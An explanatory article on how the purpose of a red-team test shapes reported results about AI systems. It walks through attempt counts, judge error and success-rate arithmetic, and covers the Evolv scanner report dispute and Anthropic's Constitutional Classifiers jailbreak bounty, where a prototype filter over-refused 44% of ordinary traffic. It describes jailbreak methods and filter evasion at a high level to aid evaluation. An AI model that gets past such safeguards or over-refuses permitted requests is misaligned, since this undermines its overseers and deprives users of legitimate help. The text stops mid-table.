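# Red-teaming as marketing: how the purpose of an adversarial test shapes what is reported about an AI system

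## What red-teaming is and how its purpose enters a test

Red-teaming is probing a system as an adversary would, to find faults or harmful behaviour. In artificial intelligence, it mostly means sending a chatbot, or the model underneath it, requests meant to make it do things the developer wants it never to do, such as explain how to make a poison, reveal private data or write abuse. The attackers may be employees, hired specialists, volunteers or other AI models. Developers usually report the results in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests at release. Governments, universities, security firms and competitors also run such tests.

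President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues pointed out that this leaves much open, including which flaws matter, who should look for them and what happens to the findings. The definition also doesn't specify the purpose of the test.

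A test's sponsor is whoever orders or pays for it, and may also be the tester. Discovery testing aims to find unknown faults so that someone can act on them. Promotional testing is red-teaming that a sponsor commissions, designs or publishes mainly to support a claim that benefits the sponsor. Testing is outcome-driven when the desire for a particular result influences the design, the stopping point or the report, whether or not anyone intends it. A finding from promotional testing can still be true. Suppose a locksmith who sells locks opens a competitor's lock in ten seconds but fails to open nine others. The lock did open, but the sales motive can affect which locks the locksmith tried and whether customers hear about the nine failures.

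### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computing in the 1980s, when independent evaluators attacked classified systems and reported the weaknesses. In the 1990s, organisations hired "tiger teams" for much the same work. AI developers then borrowed the term from computer security. In August 2023, the White House co-hosted a competition at the hacker conference DEF CON in which attendees attacked eight language models. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted at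 the time that the event suggested AI red-teaming consists mainly of typing prompts.

Military planners learned early that a sponsor's preference for one outcome can distort a test. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) recounts that the Japanese navy gamed its plan for the Battle of Midway beforehand, and several of its carriers sank in the game. The umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending the officers behind the plan. The carriers were then sunk in the battle itself. A newer dispute, over Millennium Challenge 2002, a US exercise with 13,500 participants, prompted the article. General Paul Van Riper, who commanded the opposing force, reportedly withdrew in protest at what he saw as a determination to rig the game. The article left the question of rigging open, but the command that ran the exercise later conceded in its own report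 that constraints on the opposing side had left the end state scripted. Rega's *MEB and MEB Red Teams*, a paper from the US Marine Corps staff college, lists independence among the conditions a red team needs so that the bureaucracy around it does not "capture" it.

The official definition of a red team in American computer security includes a purpose. According to the *red team* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the team emulates an adversary to improve the organisation's security, by showing what successful attacks would do and what works for the defenders. AI has no comparably settled definition, and the term now covers several activities that security people would keep separate.

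A benchmark gives every model the same fixed tasks and scores them by the same rule, so models can be compared. A red-teamer, unlike a benchmark, adapts to what the model does, which is why *Reality Check* (2025) credits red-teaming with the ability to simulate real use. In a penetration test, hired experts try to break into a particular computer system; red-teaming in the older security sense starts from an adversary and maps the weaknesses that adversary could use. Practitioners disagree about where one ends and the other begins. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. One security practitioner told them that penetration tests belong among the routine checks before release, that red teams exist to find what nobody has considered, and that much of what is called AI red-teaming is just routine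 checking.

An audit compares a system or an organisation with a stated standard and ends in a verdict. A red-team finding cannot supply a verdict, since it "does not establish compliance, safety, or legality" (*From Battlefield to Boardroom*, 2026). CSET (2025), reporting on a workshop with participants from universities, government and industry, explained that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does, yet people often treat the result as a guarantee. This difference matters when money is involved. Anyone with access can try to repeat a successful attack, whatever the finder's motive, but the strength of a failed search as evidence depends on the effort behind it, and the sponsor usually decides how much effort that is.

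### What a test can be for

A sponsor who tests for discovery wants a long and varied list of faults. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the primary objective of existing practice as a view of a system's entire "harm surface", every place where it could do damage. A sponsor who needs assurance wants to show a customer or regulator that competent people have tried to break the product. Sponsors can also use the result for promotion, to help sell the product, or to discredit a rival by showing that its model gives way where theirs holds. In policy advocacy, a company, campaign group or government agency uses a model's behaviour under attack to argue for a law or a ban.

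One test often serves several of these purposes. An industry practitioner whom Singh and colleagues call Jasmine said her team red-teams because good evaluations of generative models are scarce, so "red-teaming is our evaluation to some extent". Her company therefore uses the same exercise to find faults in its product and as evidence that the product is good enough. Engineers can fix the faults it finds, and the launch announcement can then report those repairs.

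Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, place reassurance near the centre of red-teaming. They argue that it eases the fears of the public, governments and financial stakeholders, and that companies have strong reasons to want this, because business clients ask for chatbots that do not invent things and the first firm to "tame" its products could capture the market. They point to OpenAI, which featured its red-teaming prominently on the page announcing its video model Sora in early 2024, and to Google, whose short documentary about its own red team had passed a million views by 2025. They write that what little the public knows about AI red-teaming comes from Silicon Valley's promotional materials. Their essay offers observations and does not measure how much anyone was reassured. All four authors work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft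 has its own red team to advertise, which if anything makes their candour more useful.

A promotional purpose can bias a test's results in either direction. The seller of a chatbot wants few successful attacks, while the seller of a filter for chatbots wants many without the filter and few with it. A developer who wants its model to seem extraordinarily capable may welcome a frightening result. Because the bias is not always towards good news, a reader has to ask which number would have helped the sponsor, and then look at the choices that could have produced it.

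### The choices in a test

A chatbot on sale consists of a model plus safeguards, which are training, filters and other measures meant to stop the model from causing harm. A tester can attack the bare model, the guarded one, or a whole product that reads email and browses the web. If the purpose is to discover flaws, it is useful to test both the version users will meet and an unguarded copy, because the difference shows what the safeguards contribute. CSET recommended this comparison. A developer that wants a good figure tests the most heavily guarded configuration, even if few customers use it. A rival, or a firm selling protection, tests the barest one and puts the product's name in the headline.

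The next choice is the threat model, which specifies the attacker the test is meant to represent, including their means and goal. A bored teenager and a well-funded criminal group call for different tests. A sponsor that wants to discover problems picks the attackers who could do the most harm, including those it would rather not think about. A sponsor that wants to promote a product picks an attacker the product can beat, or a threat that sounds terrible. Sponsors and researchers can also choose poor tests without a promotional motive. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a large study of jailbreaks, inputs that make a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The study used 160 supposedly forbidden requests, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. It reported a success rate above 80% for political requests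 against two OpenAI models, despite the company's ban on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one of the ten requests in that category clearly violated the policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless.

A test meant for discovery needs testers who lose nothing by reporting bad news, while one meant for promotion benefits from famous testers with narrow instructions. External testers work outside the developer, but the developer may still choose them, pay them or edit their reports. An independent tester is an external one whose selection, pay and right to publish do not depend on the result. Employees know the system best, but Feffer and colleagues think conflicts of interest may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while outsiders who might recommend it seldom have the power to make it happen. Companies sometimes reward outside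 experts with "clout, API credits, job opportunities, or bragging rights", Gillespie and colleagues report, and employees may have signed agreements that forbid them to speak.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how much instructions alone affect the results of red-teaming. The researchers took the instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for changing the model under attack. Instructions with worked examples produced successful attacks 21.7% of the time, against 14.4% without. Adding explicit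 definitions of harm went with a lower rate, 15.1% against 18.7%. These last two comparisons are weaker evidence because only some of the source texts had examples or definitions, and other features of those texts may explain the differences. The result for the kind of harm does not have that problem, and the paper concludes that coverage is largely "a design decision, not a discovery". A sponsor can therefore limit what a test reports about a particular danger by leaving it out of the instructions.

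Time and access limit what testers can find. The same 2026 study found time limits ranging from thirty minutes to two weeks across 228 exercises and methods. The earlier survey by Feffer and colleagues described crowdworkers and conference visitors who had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to try attacks that succeeded easily, so harder kinds of attack could remain untested. But two developers mentioned six to seven months of red-teaming before release. The claim "experts tested the model" could describe either a short exercise or a months-long one. A discovery tester asks for the time, tools and inside knowledge that a serious adversary would have. A vendor can restrict all three and still report truthfully that nobody got through, while a rival can give its testers privileges that no real attacker would have.

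The usual headline figure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, that produced the forbidden result. Reports do not always make clear which of the two they use. The rate also depends on what counts as the forbidden result. If a model agrees to explain a nerve agent and then produces nonsense, a lenient rule counts the attack as a success and a strict one does not. The judge is very often another AI model, which makes errors of its own. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. If the judge catches 90% of one system's real failures but also flags 30% of its harmless answers, the measured rate is 60%. If it catches 76% of the other system's failures and flags 16% of its harmless answers, the measured rate is 46%. The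 second system looks safer only because the judge makes different errors on it. A tester who wants to discover weaknesses would have people check samples of the judge's rulings for each system separately, but a sponsor whose system is already ahead by 14 points has little reason to pay for that.

Sponsors can also choose comparison systems that flatter their product. A chart that compares a new product with last year's version of a competitor's, or with a model that its maker released without safeguards, is flattering even if every number is accurate. When the purpose is discovery, the most useful comparison is usually with the sponsor's own previous version under the same attacks, because it shows whether the repairs worked.

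The decision about when to stop testing gets less attention than it deserves. A team can fix its budget in advance, or continue until new attacks stop revealing new kinds of fault. It can also stop after a week without finding any faults, or as soon as someone gets a screenshot likely to spread widely. Someone then decides what to publish. Withholding results can be justified because publishing a working jailbreak helps attackers, but a sponsor can use the same justification to hide an embarrassing result. One partial remedy is pre-registration, which means publishing the plan, the measures and the pass mark before the test begins so that readers can later see what is missing.

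### The arithmetic of attempts

Suppose one attack attempt succeeds with probability *p*. It fails with probability 1−*p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1−*p*)^*k*. At least one therefore succeeds with probability

1 − (1−*p*)^*k*.

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 98% chance in 392.

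Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that compared its own jailbreak with an established one on a version of Meta's Llama 2 model. The paper reported success on 89% of requests for its own jailbreak and 31% for the established one. The new method's score came from sampling 392 answers per request and picking out the most promising, while the older method's came from a single answer per request. A second study reported that 31% of its forbidden requests worked on a small Llama 2 model when testers simply asked once. Chouldechova and colleagues asked 50 times, with the model's randomness turned up and no jailbreak, and got at least one success on 83% of requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that study had scored 88%, though with a different judge, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

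An average can also hide how successes are distributed across requests. Suppose attacks on two AI systems both have an average success rate of 1% per attempt across 100 forbidden requests. In the first system, every request has a 1% chance of working, so 100 attempts at each will succeed at least once on about 63 of them. In the second, one request always works and the other 99 never do, so the same number of attempts will succeed on only one. A test with one attempt per request can hardly distinguish the two systems.

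When no attack succeeds, a tester can honestly report only an upper bound on the success rate. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing zero successes in *n* independent attempts would be (1−*p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives *p* of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Zero successes in 300 attempts is therefore consistent, at 95% confidence, with any rate up to about 1%. At a 1% rate, an attacker with 100 tries succeeds about 63% of the time, as calculated above, so a system that withstood all 300 test attempts could still lose to a patient attacker more often than not.

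Both formulas assume that attempts are independent and that the chance of success stays constant. Neither assumption holds when an attacker learns from earlier attempts. The attacker learns something from each refusal about where the safeguard lies, and a trick that works once will probably work again. Suppose the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after every failure. The probability of at least one success in 20 attempts is then about 90%, compared with 18% if the chance stays at 1%. In the 2026 experiment by Feffer and colleagues, the attack prompts failed as first written and succeeded only after an automatic procedure had refined them using the target's answers. The upper bound also becomes less reliable, because 300 rewordings of one idea provide far less information than 300 different ideas, and because a bound computed from past attacks does not cover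 techniques invented later.

### One model, two headlines

Each time a hypothetical chatbot receives a forbidden request, it has a 2% chance of giving a complete, usable answer and a further 3% chance of giving a partial one. Two sponsors test it with the same 100 requests. For simplicity, every request is equally hard and the attempts are independent.

| Expected share of requests that succeed | Only complete answers count | Partial answers count too |
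|---|---|---|
| One attempt per request | 2% | 5% |
| 50 attempts per request | 64% | 92% |

The developer sends each request once, counts only complete answers and announces that the chatbot resists 98% of attacks. A firm that sells protective filters sends each request 50 times, counts partial answers too, and announces that the chatbot fails on 92% of harmful requests. Both figures are true and describe the same model. Most of the gap comes from the number of attempts, which is the detail most likely to be in the technical appendix but missing from the press release. The right cell of the table depends on the attacker. The top row applies to someone who asks once on a whim, and the bottom row to someone with a script and a free evening. Someone running a discovery test would report all four cells, then spend most of their effort finding out which requests got through and why, which the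 table doesn't show.

The developer could further improve its odds of a clean result by commissioning several small tests and publishing only a clean one. With only 30 requests, one attempt each and the strict rule, a test has about a 55% chance of recording no successful attacks. With three such tests, the chance that at least one is clean rises to about 91%. "No successful attacks" would accurately describe the published test, and the rule of three would put the upper bound on the attack success rate at 10%.

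### What researchers have found in practice

The 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues is still the usual starting point for evidence on real exercises. It covers six: Microsoft's test of Bing Chat, OpenAI's of GPT-4, DeepMind's of Gopher, Anthropic's of two generations of Claude, and the public event at DEF CON. Their purposes were often vague, with broad goals such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour outnumbering specific ones. Some of what organisations called red-teaming was closer to open-ended play with a new model. Feffer and colleagues found no standard for disclosure. The organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three cases, and the full set, 38,961 attacks, in only one. All six exercises found problems, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. Where developers described repairs, outsiders often could not tell whether the repairs had worked.

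The team also found no agreement across 104 research papers on what red-teaming is, who should do it or what resources the adversary should have. Sixty-nine of the papers dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nearly everyone recognises, such as leaked private data. The team concluded that invoking red-teaming as an answer to every safety worry "verges on security theater", and wrote a set of questions for people planning future exercises. They had only public documents, so a company that tested well but published little would look bad in their survey. They also found that in every case red-teaming had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

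Red-teaming inside companies is harder to observe. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work close to it, in technology companies, outside contractors, universities and government projects. Eleven described red-teaming that began only after the software existed, and four said it happened just before public release, when any serious finding means expensive rework. One contractor recalled that by the fifth day of a test the boss was hinting that the blue team, the defending side, should win, since that would save "a lot of potential trouble later on".

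Another tester's team had attacked weather-prediction software, reached its back end and fabricated disaster reports with some entertaining touches. Management at first liked the material and thought it could drive traffic to the product on social media. But when it became clear that the defenders could not fix the weakness, the same finding was no longer useful to the sponsor, and the managers angrily ordered the attacks to stop.

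Other interviewees described subtler steering. Testers at one social media platform each monitored an assigned list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond it. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the model would repeat them. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the firm aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators seldom single anyone out and being the safest would lose it customers. Some accounts were more encouraging. One team building a psychological therapy product arranged for human counsellors to see test users in distress.

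We can't tell from seventeen interviews in one country how common any of this is. More than half of the interviewees had done the work for less than a year, and their employers had no chance to respond. But the interviewees describe being pressured through hints and reassignments, which would not be visible in a published success rate.

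## A company pays for a test of its own product: the Evolv weapons scanner

Pressure on testers seldom leaves a written record, but a public-records request brought out more than 1,000 pages of drafts and emails about a 2021 test of Evolv Express, a walk-through weapons scanner. The scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of objects, and its software, which the maker, Evolv, describes as AI, distinguishes weapons from phones and keys. Visitors don't have to stop or empty their pockets, so in principle a venue can admit a crowd faster and with fewer guards than it could with metal detectors. Operators can raise the sensitivity, which catches more weapons but causes more false alarms. By late 2024 more than 800 American schools had the scanners, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law.

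The scanner's adversary is anyone who wants to carry a weapon past it. Records from ordinary use don't measure how often such people succeed. Evolv (2024) reported that its scanners detected over 200,000 knives in 2023, but the number they missed is unknown. The digital-rights group EFF reported that 2,749 scans in a New York subway trial gave 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns, but the number of missed weapons is unknown there too. To measure misses, a tester has to hide a known weapon and walk it through the scanner. This is a form of red-teaming in which the attack is a hidden weapon instead of a prompt, and the attack success rate is the share of walkthroughs that raise no alarm. The organisation that ran the 2021 test called it an "operational exercise" and gave "demonstrating advertised capabilities" as one of its purposes.

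### The exercise in Columbus

That organisation was the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi. It publishes white papers on security products to help stadium managers decide what to buy. In October 2021 it took three evaluators to a professional soccer match in Columbus, Ohio, where Evolv Express was screening the crowd. They were a retired Secret Service agent and two security representatives from live events and professional sport. Evolv said it had not picked them. In a post about the results, it stressed how realistic the conditions were, with the scanners outdoors on a cold night and the usual security staff working without a special briefing.

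Evolv paid for the exercise. IPVM, a subscription research firm that covers security equipment, reported in *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* that a draft agreement named Evolv as "SPONSOR" and set a fixed price. Two people familiar with the costs estimated the price at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two luncheons at a listed price of $10,000 each. Daniel Ward, the NCS4 director in charge of the exercise, took part in sponsorship discussions while it was under way. The white paper mentioned none of this, and Evolv's post called NCS4 a "trusted, fully independent third party". Evolv later pointed out that every manufacturer must pay to take part. That is a fair reply to any suggestion of special treatment, but it doesn't explain why Evolv left the payment out of its marketing.

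A fixed fee doesn't depend on the result, so the payment alone need not have compromised NCS4's independence. Evolv's influence over the criteria mattered more. In July 2021 NCS4 sent the company a template for the list of criteria that evaluators would use to score the scanner. Evolv wrote the first draft, revised it several times and delivered the final version the day before the test. IPVM found no email in which NCS4 objected to the design. Ward did find the list "a bit on the short side", and suggested that this was "a great time to showcase anything you find yourself frequenting during demos".

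The resulting criterion for knives was whether the scanner could detect ferrous (iron-containing) blades longer than five inches, with no required detection rate. IPVM noted that NCS4 usually sets numerical thresholds and that its knife requirements for a competitor, Patriot One, had been far more extensive. The evaluators also did not test the scanner with laptops, umbrellas or other large harmless objects, which were known to cause false alarms.

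The final list had 41 functional areas, and the scanner's composite score was 2.84 on a scale from zero to three. Evolv said this meant that Express had, on average, met the criteria. The score covers more than detection, so 2.84 out of 3 does not mean a detection rate of 95%. According to IPVM, knife detection carried the same weight as a red icon that appears when a tablet loses its connection. Evolv earned full marks for the icon and 1.3 for knives. With about 40 areas of equal weight, a scanner that missed every knife and scored zero in that area would have lost only about 0.03 more, for a composite of 2.81.

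### Two versions of one report

When NCS4 circulated a draft in December 2021, Richard Abraham, the Evolv executive who managed the exercise, replied that "the results appear lower than expected". Over the next three months the draft went through at least 14 versions and became two reports. The public one was 25 pages long and the private one 52, according to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*. Evolv showed the private report to customers and prospective buyers under a non-disclosure agreement. IPVM got a copy because someone mistakenly released it in response to the records request.

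The private report gave separate scores for eight kinds of weapon test, while the public one gave a single average of 2.7. Knives scored 1.3, so the other seven must have averaged about 2.9. Readers of the public version could not see that the knife score was so much lower.

BBC News reported in *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* (2022) that the scanner missed large knives in ten of 24 walkthroughs, or 42%. The sample is small, and if the walkthroughs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 24% to 61%. (IPVM put the detection rate for all knives at 53%, while NBC Chicago's figure of 58% matches the BBC's.) The scanner never detected certain knives, which matters more to an attacker than the average miss rate. The evaluators had used one of its highest sensitivity settings. They wrote that it "was incapable of detecting every knife"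 and recommended "full transparency to potential customers". Neither remark appeared in the public version.

The scanner did much better on guns. It detected many types every time and very small pistols 92% of the time. An evaluator noted that the rate for those pistols had been 100% before "additional rigors", so all the misses came after the testers made the task harder. The 92% combines the easier and harder passes, so the rate on the harder passes must have been lower.

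The drafts show how the negative findings were removed from the public text. In a version dated 19 January 2022, an Evolv employee used tracked changes to delete the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected". Evolv staff also deleted the 1.3. In a warning that umbrellas and similar objects "will" cause false alerts, Abraham changed "will" to "may". The day before publication, Dana Loof, Evolv's chief marketing officer, asked whether NCS4 could delete a score of 2.3 for the audible alarm. NCS4 kept that score. After Evolv called a 2.0 for a feature related to sensitivity settings "a bit low", NCS4 withdrew the score and marked the feature as unrated.

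NCS4 denied that Evolv had edited the report. It said the tracked changes were a way of collecting comments and that the evaluators themselves approved any change to their remarks. It also said it had altered no individual ratings and had dropped the 2.0 because the evaluators hadn't observed the feature adequately. IPVM objected that the original draft listed ratings for that feature from all three evaluators. Evolv did not dispute the private report's conclusions. It said it had never requested changes to scores, which is hard to reconcile with Loof's email. NCS4 also said that its white papers, which lack the controls of proper research, are not "a validation of capabilities", although Evolv had advertised this one as "third party validation".

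### Which omissions secrecy can justify

Evolv defended the shorter report mainly by arguing that the full one would be "a blueprint of how to get around the security screening process". In an open letter attacking IPVM's coverage, Evolv (2024) quoted John Pistole, a former deputy director of the FBI, on the attempt to bomb a flight to Detroit on Christmas Day 2009. According to Pistole, Al-Qaeda had learned from online research that most airport checks could not detect non-metallic bombs. The concern is serious, and the BBC respected it by leaving out further details about bombs.

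The risk of helping attackers justifies some of the omissions. A list of the knives that always got through would show an attacker which ones to carry, and photographs of the test weapons would be nearly as useful. Whether to withhold the overall knife score is harder to judge. Publishing it would have shown attackers that a knife was more likely to get through than a gun, and might have weakened the scanner's value as a deterrent. But it would also have shown head teachers that they needed to keep searching bags. Attackers can find such a weakness by trying. BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* reports that staff in Utica, New York, found knives on three students after tip-offs, and that the students said they had walked through the scanners with them. The people relying on the scanner had no comparable way to find out, which on balance favours publishing the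 score.

Security concerns don't explain the other omissions. No attacker gains anything from learning that Evolv paid for the exercise, drafted the criteria or disliked its score for the alarm sound. Secrecy also can't excuse a public claim that the secret results contradict, because the company could have avoided informing attackers by not mentioning knives at all. Instead, Peter George, then Evolv's chief executive, said in 2021 that the company had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives".

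Evolv responds that buyers received the full facts in private. Evolv's *NCS4 Full Report Request* page limits access to "qualified security professionals with direct responsibility for deployment", which excludes most parents and concertgoers. Buyers may not all have known what to ask for, either. The Utica school board bought scanners for 13 schools in March 2022, the month the white paper came out. That October, a student carried a knife into one of the schools and stabbed another student. The superintendent said an investigation determined only after the stabbing that the system "was not designed to detect knives". Evolv didn't answer when the BBC asked whether it had told schools about the test results.

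Other customers were satisfied. A school security director in Niagara Falls told Cera and Koppelman (*Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*) that the company had been "nothing but forthright". Another tested the scanners by having law-enforcement officers carry weapons through them, and said Evolv had been open about small knives getting through at lighter settings. An investment firm affiliated with the article's publisher held Evolv shares at the time, so this evidence also comes from an interested party.

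### "Tested and validated"

In February 2024 Evolv published a rebuttal of its critics that listed outside tests of its scanner. It named Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), a government body, among the testers who had "concluded" that the scanner was "highly effective at detecting firearms and many other types of weapons". Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims* recounts that the BBC then discovered that the NPSA doesn't do this kind of testing. Evolv changed the wording to say that Metrix NDT, a British company it had commissioned, had "tested and validated" the scanner against NPSA standards.

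Metrix rejected that too, and told the BBC it was "not correct to say we 'validated' the system". Its managing director, Nick Fox, confirmed that the firm had tested the scanner against NPSA specifications, but said it was not within its remit "to pass any value judgements on the results".

Validation requires someone to compare the measurements with a requirement and judge them good enough. A competitor, Thruvision (2026), described testing under a related NPSA method as "not pass/fail". If the method Metrix used works the same way, Evolv had no pass mark to meet. Evolv made that judgment itself and attributed it to the tester, and the amended rebuttal still contains the words "tested and validated". Outsiders can't easily judge the measurements because Evolv shares the Metrix report only with customers and prospective customers, under a non-disclosure agreement.

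Evolv corrected a second item in the same list, a designation under the SAFETY Act (a US law on anti-terrorism technology) that it had presented as third-party testing. The Department of Homeland Security evaluates existing evidence for such designations and runs no new test. Even so, Evolv's *Third-Party Testing* page, whose newest items date from August 2024, describes the designation as "validating its reliability at detecting concealed weapons".

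### The regulator's case

On 26 November 2024 the FTC's five commissioners voted unanimously to file a complaint against Evolv, together with a settlement, under the general US ban on deceptive business practices. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the complaint's two counts. In the first, the FTC alleged that Express failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average sensitivity settings, and that false alarms rose to as much as 50% at higher settings. In the second, it alleged that Evolv had promoted the NCS4 report as independent validation without disclosing that Evolv had helped design the exercise, worked with NCS4 to remove negative information and sponsored luncheons.

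These remain allegations, despite the word "finds" in NBC Chicago's headline. Evolv neither admitted nor denied them, and no court ruled on the facts. The FTC's second count closely matches what IPVM had reported two years earlier, but IPVM reported more than the FTC alleged. The 42% miss rate and the deleted sentences come from documents that IPVM obtained, and the $20,000 estimate is based on its two unnamed sources. Ferguson's summary mentions the luncheons but no fee for the exercise. The FTC named only Evolv as a defendant, and NCS4 has stood by its process.

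A federal magistrate judge entered the settlement as a court order on 5 December 2024. It restricts ten kinds of claim, including any about "testing, or the results of any testing". The order, which the court filed with the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), allows such claims if they are not misleading and rest on competent and reliable evidence, although EFF described it as banning them altogether. Qualified people must have produced the evidence objectively, by methods their profession accepts, and it must be sufficient "in light of the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence". That last condition would make it hard for Evolv to advertise a favourable average again while keeping a contrary result in a private version. The order does not explicitly require Evolv to name a test's sponsor, though omitting the sponsor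 could make a claim misleading.

Evolv paid no fine, but it had to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Commissioner Holyoak supported the complaint but argued that the FTC had no authority to create that right (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, 2024). Evolv estimated that these schools brought in about 4% of its recurring revenue, and several districts told reporters they would keep the scanners. In a statement carried by SecurityInfoWatch (*Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, 2024), the company said it was pleased that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". That is a generous reading of the complaint, given its allegation about average sensitivity settings.

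The FTC's *Evolv Technologies* case page showed no later change to the order as of September 2026. Shareholders had also sued, alleging that the company misled the market about its product, testing, contracts and accounts. Evolv agreed to pay them $15 million, and in April 2026 the shareholders asked the court for preliminary approval of the settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026). The business kept growing and added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026).

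Evolv's newer list of third-party tests leaves out NCS4. It includes tests by a Department of Homeland Security laboratory and the National Safe Skies Alliance. Evolv directs authorised organisations to request those two reports from the testers, so buyers who do so no longer depend on Evolv for a copy.

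## A developer offers prizes for breaking its safeguards: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Evolv showed its unfavourable scores only to customers and prospective buyers. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, was far more open about a test of its own product in early 2025. It paid outsiders to attack a new safeguard, then let anyone try, and published an account of how the safeguard failed.

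Constitutional Classifiers are two language models that act as filters around a chatbot. One checks each request, the other checks the answer as the chatbot writes it, and either can stop the exchange. To train them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, and used Claude to generate many examples of each. The list permits explaining school chemistry, for example, but forbids helping someone obtain restricted chemicals. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can rewrite the list and retrain the filters.

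Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that people had attacked a system with these filters for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and that the filters could be cheap enough to run and unobtrusive enough for everyday use. They concentrated on universal jailbreaks because a novice trying to make a weapon would need correct help at many steps and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. In their illustrative model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, so the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a determined person might find some of the missing steps in a textbook.

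Anthropic had a commercial interest in a good result. Its self-imposed Responsible Scaling Policy allowed it to release a model that could help novices make such weapons only if it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. In its announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic said it hoped the filters would make such releases possible.

### Two months and ten questions

Anthropic ran the first exercise through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security faults. About 800 people applied. Anthropic invited 405, choosing them for their available time, experience and ethical judgement, and counted 183 as active over the two months. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic chose so that the answers would not be hazardous. Anthropic offered $15,000 for a single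 jailbreak that got answers to all ten, and less for partial successes.

An AI grader compared each answer with those of a model without safety training and counted it as a success if it scored at least half as many points. None of the 113 reports participants submitted succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. Under a stricter rule, which required as much detail as the comparison model gave, no report succeeded on more than five. Anthropic still paid out $95,000, nearly all of it for partial successes. As Sharma and colleagues acknowledged, participants extracted some forbidden information even though none found a universal jailbreak.

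Anthropic also reported the amount of red-teaming effort cautiously. It advertised "over 3,000" hours, although its best estimate from usage logs was 4,720, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate may still be too high because Anthropic calibrated it with participants' own reports of their hours.

One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The team traced it to a software error that let some text through after the filter had flagged it, and concluded that the filter had not failed. That is reasonable in a paper about filters, but the distinction matters less to a customer, since an attacker can use a fault anywhere in the product.

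### Which version the testers attacked

A filter that refused every request would defeat every attacker, so a system's resistance to attack means little without its refusal rate. The prototype in the first exercise refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which Sharma and colleagues called impractical. A later version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In the main test of that version, Anthropic used about 10,000 automatically generated prompts instead of human attackers, and the filters cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

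The later version also had an easier job, because it covered only chemical weapons. The paper contains a third version as well, with the improved training and the original, broader list of subjects:

| Version | Subjects it blocks | How Anthropic tested its resistance | Effect on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 183 people over two months | Refused about 44% |
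| Improved, broad | The same | Replayed a sample of prompts from the human exercise | Refused about 1.74% wrongly |
| Improved, narrow | Chemical weapons | About 10,000 automated prompts | Added 0.38 percentage points to refusals |

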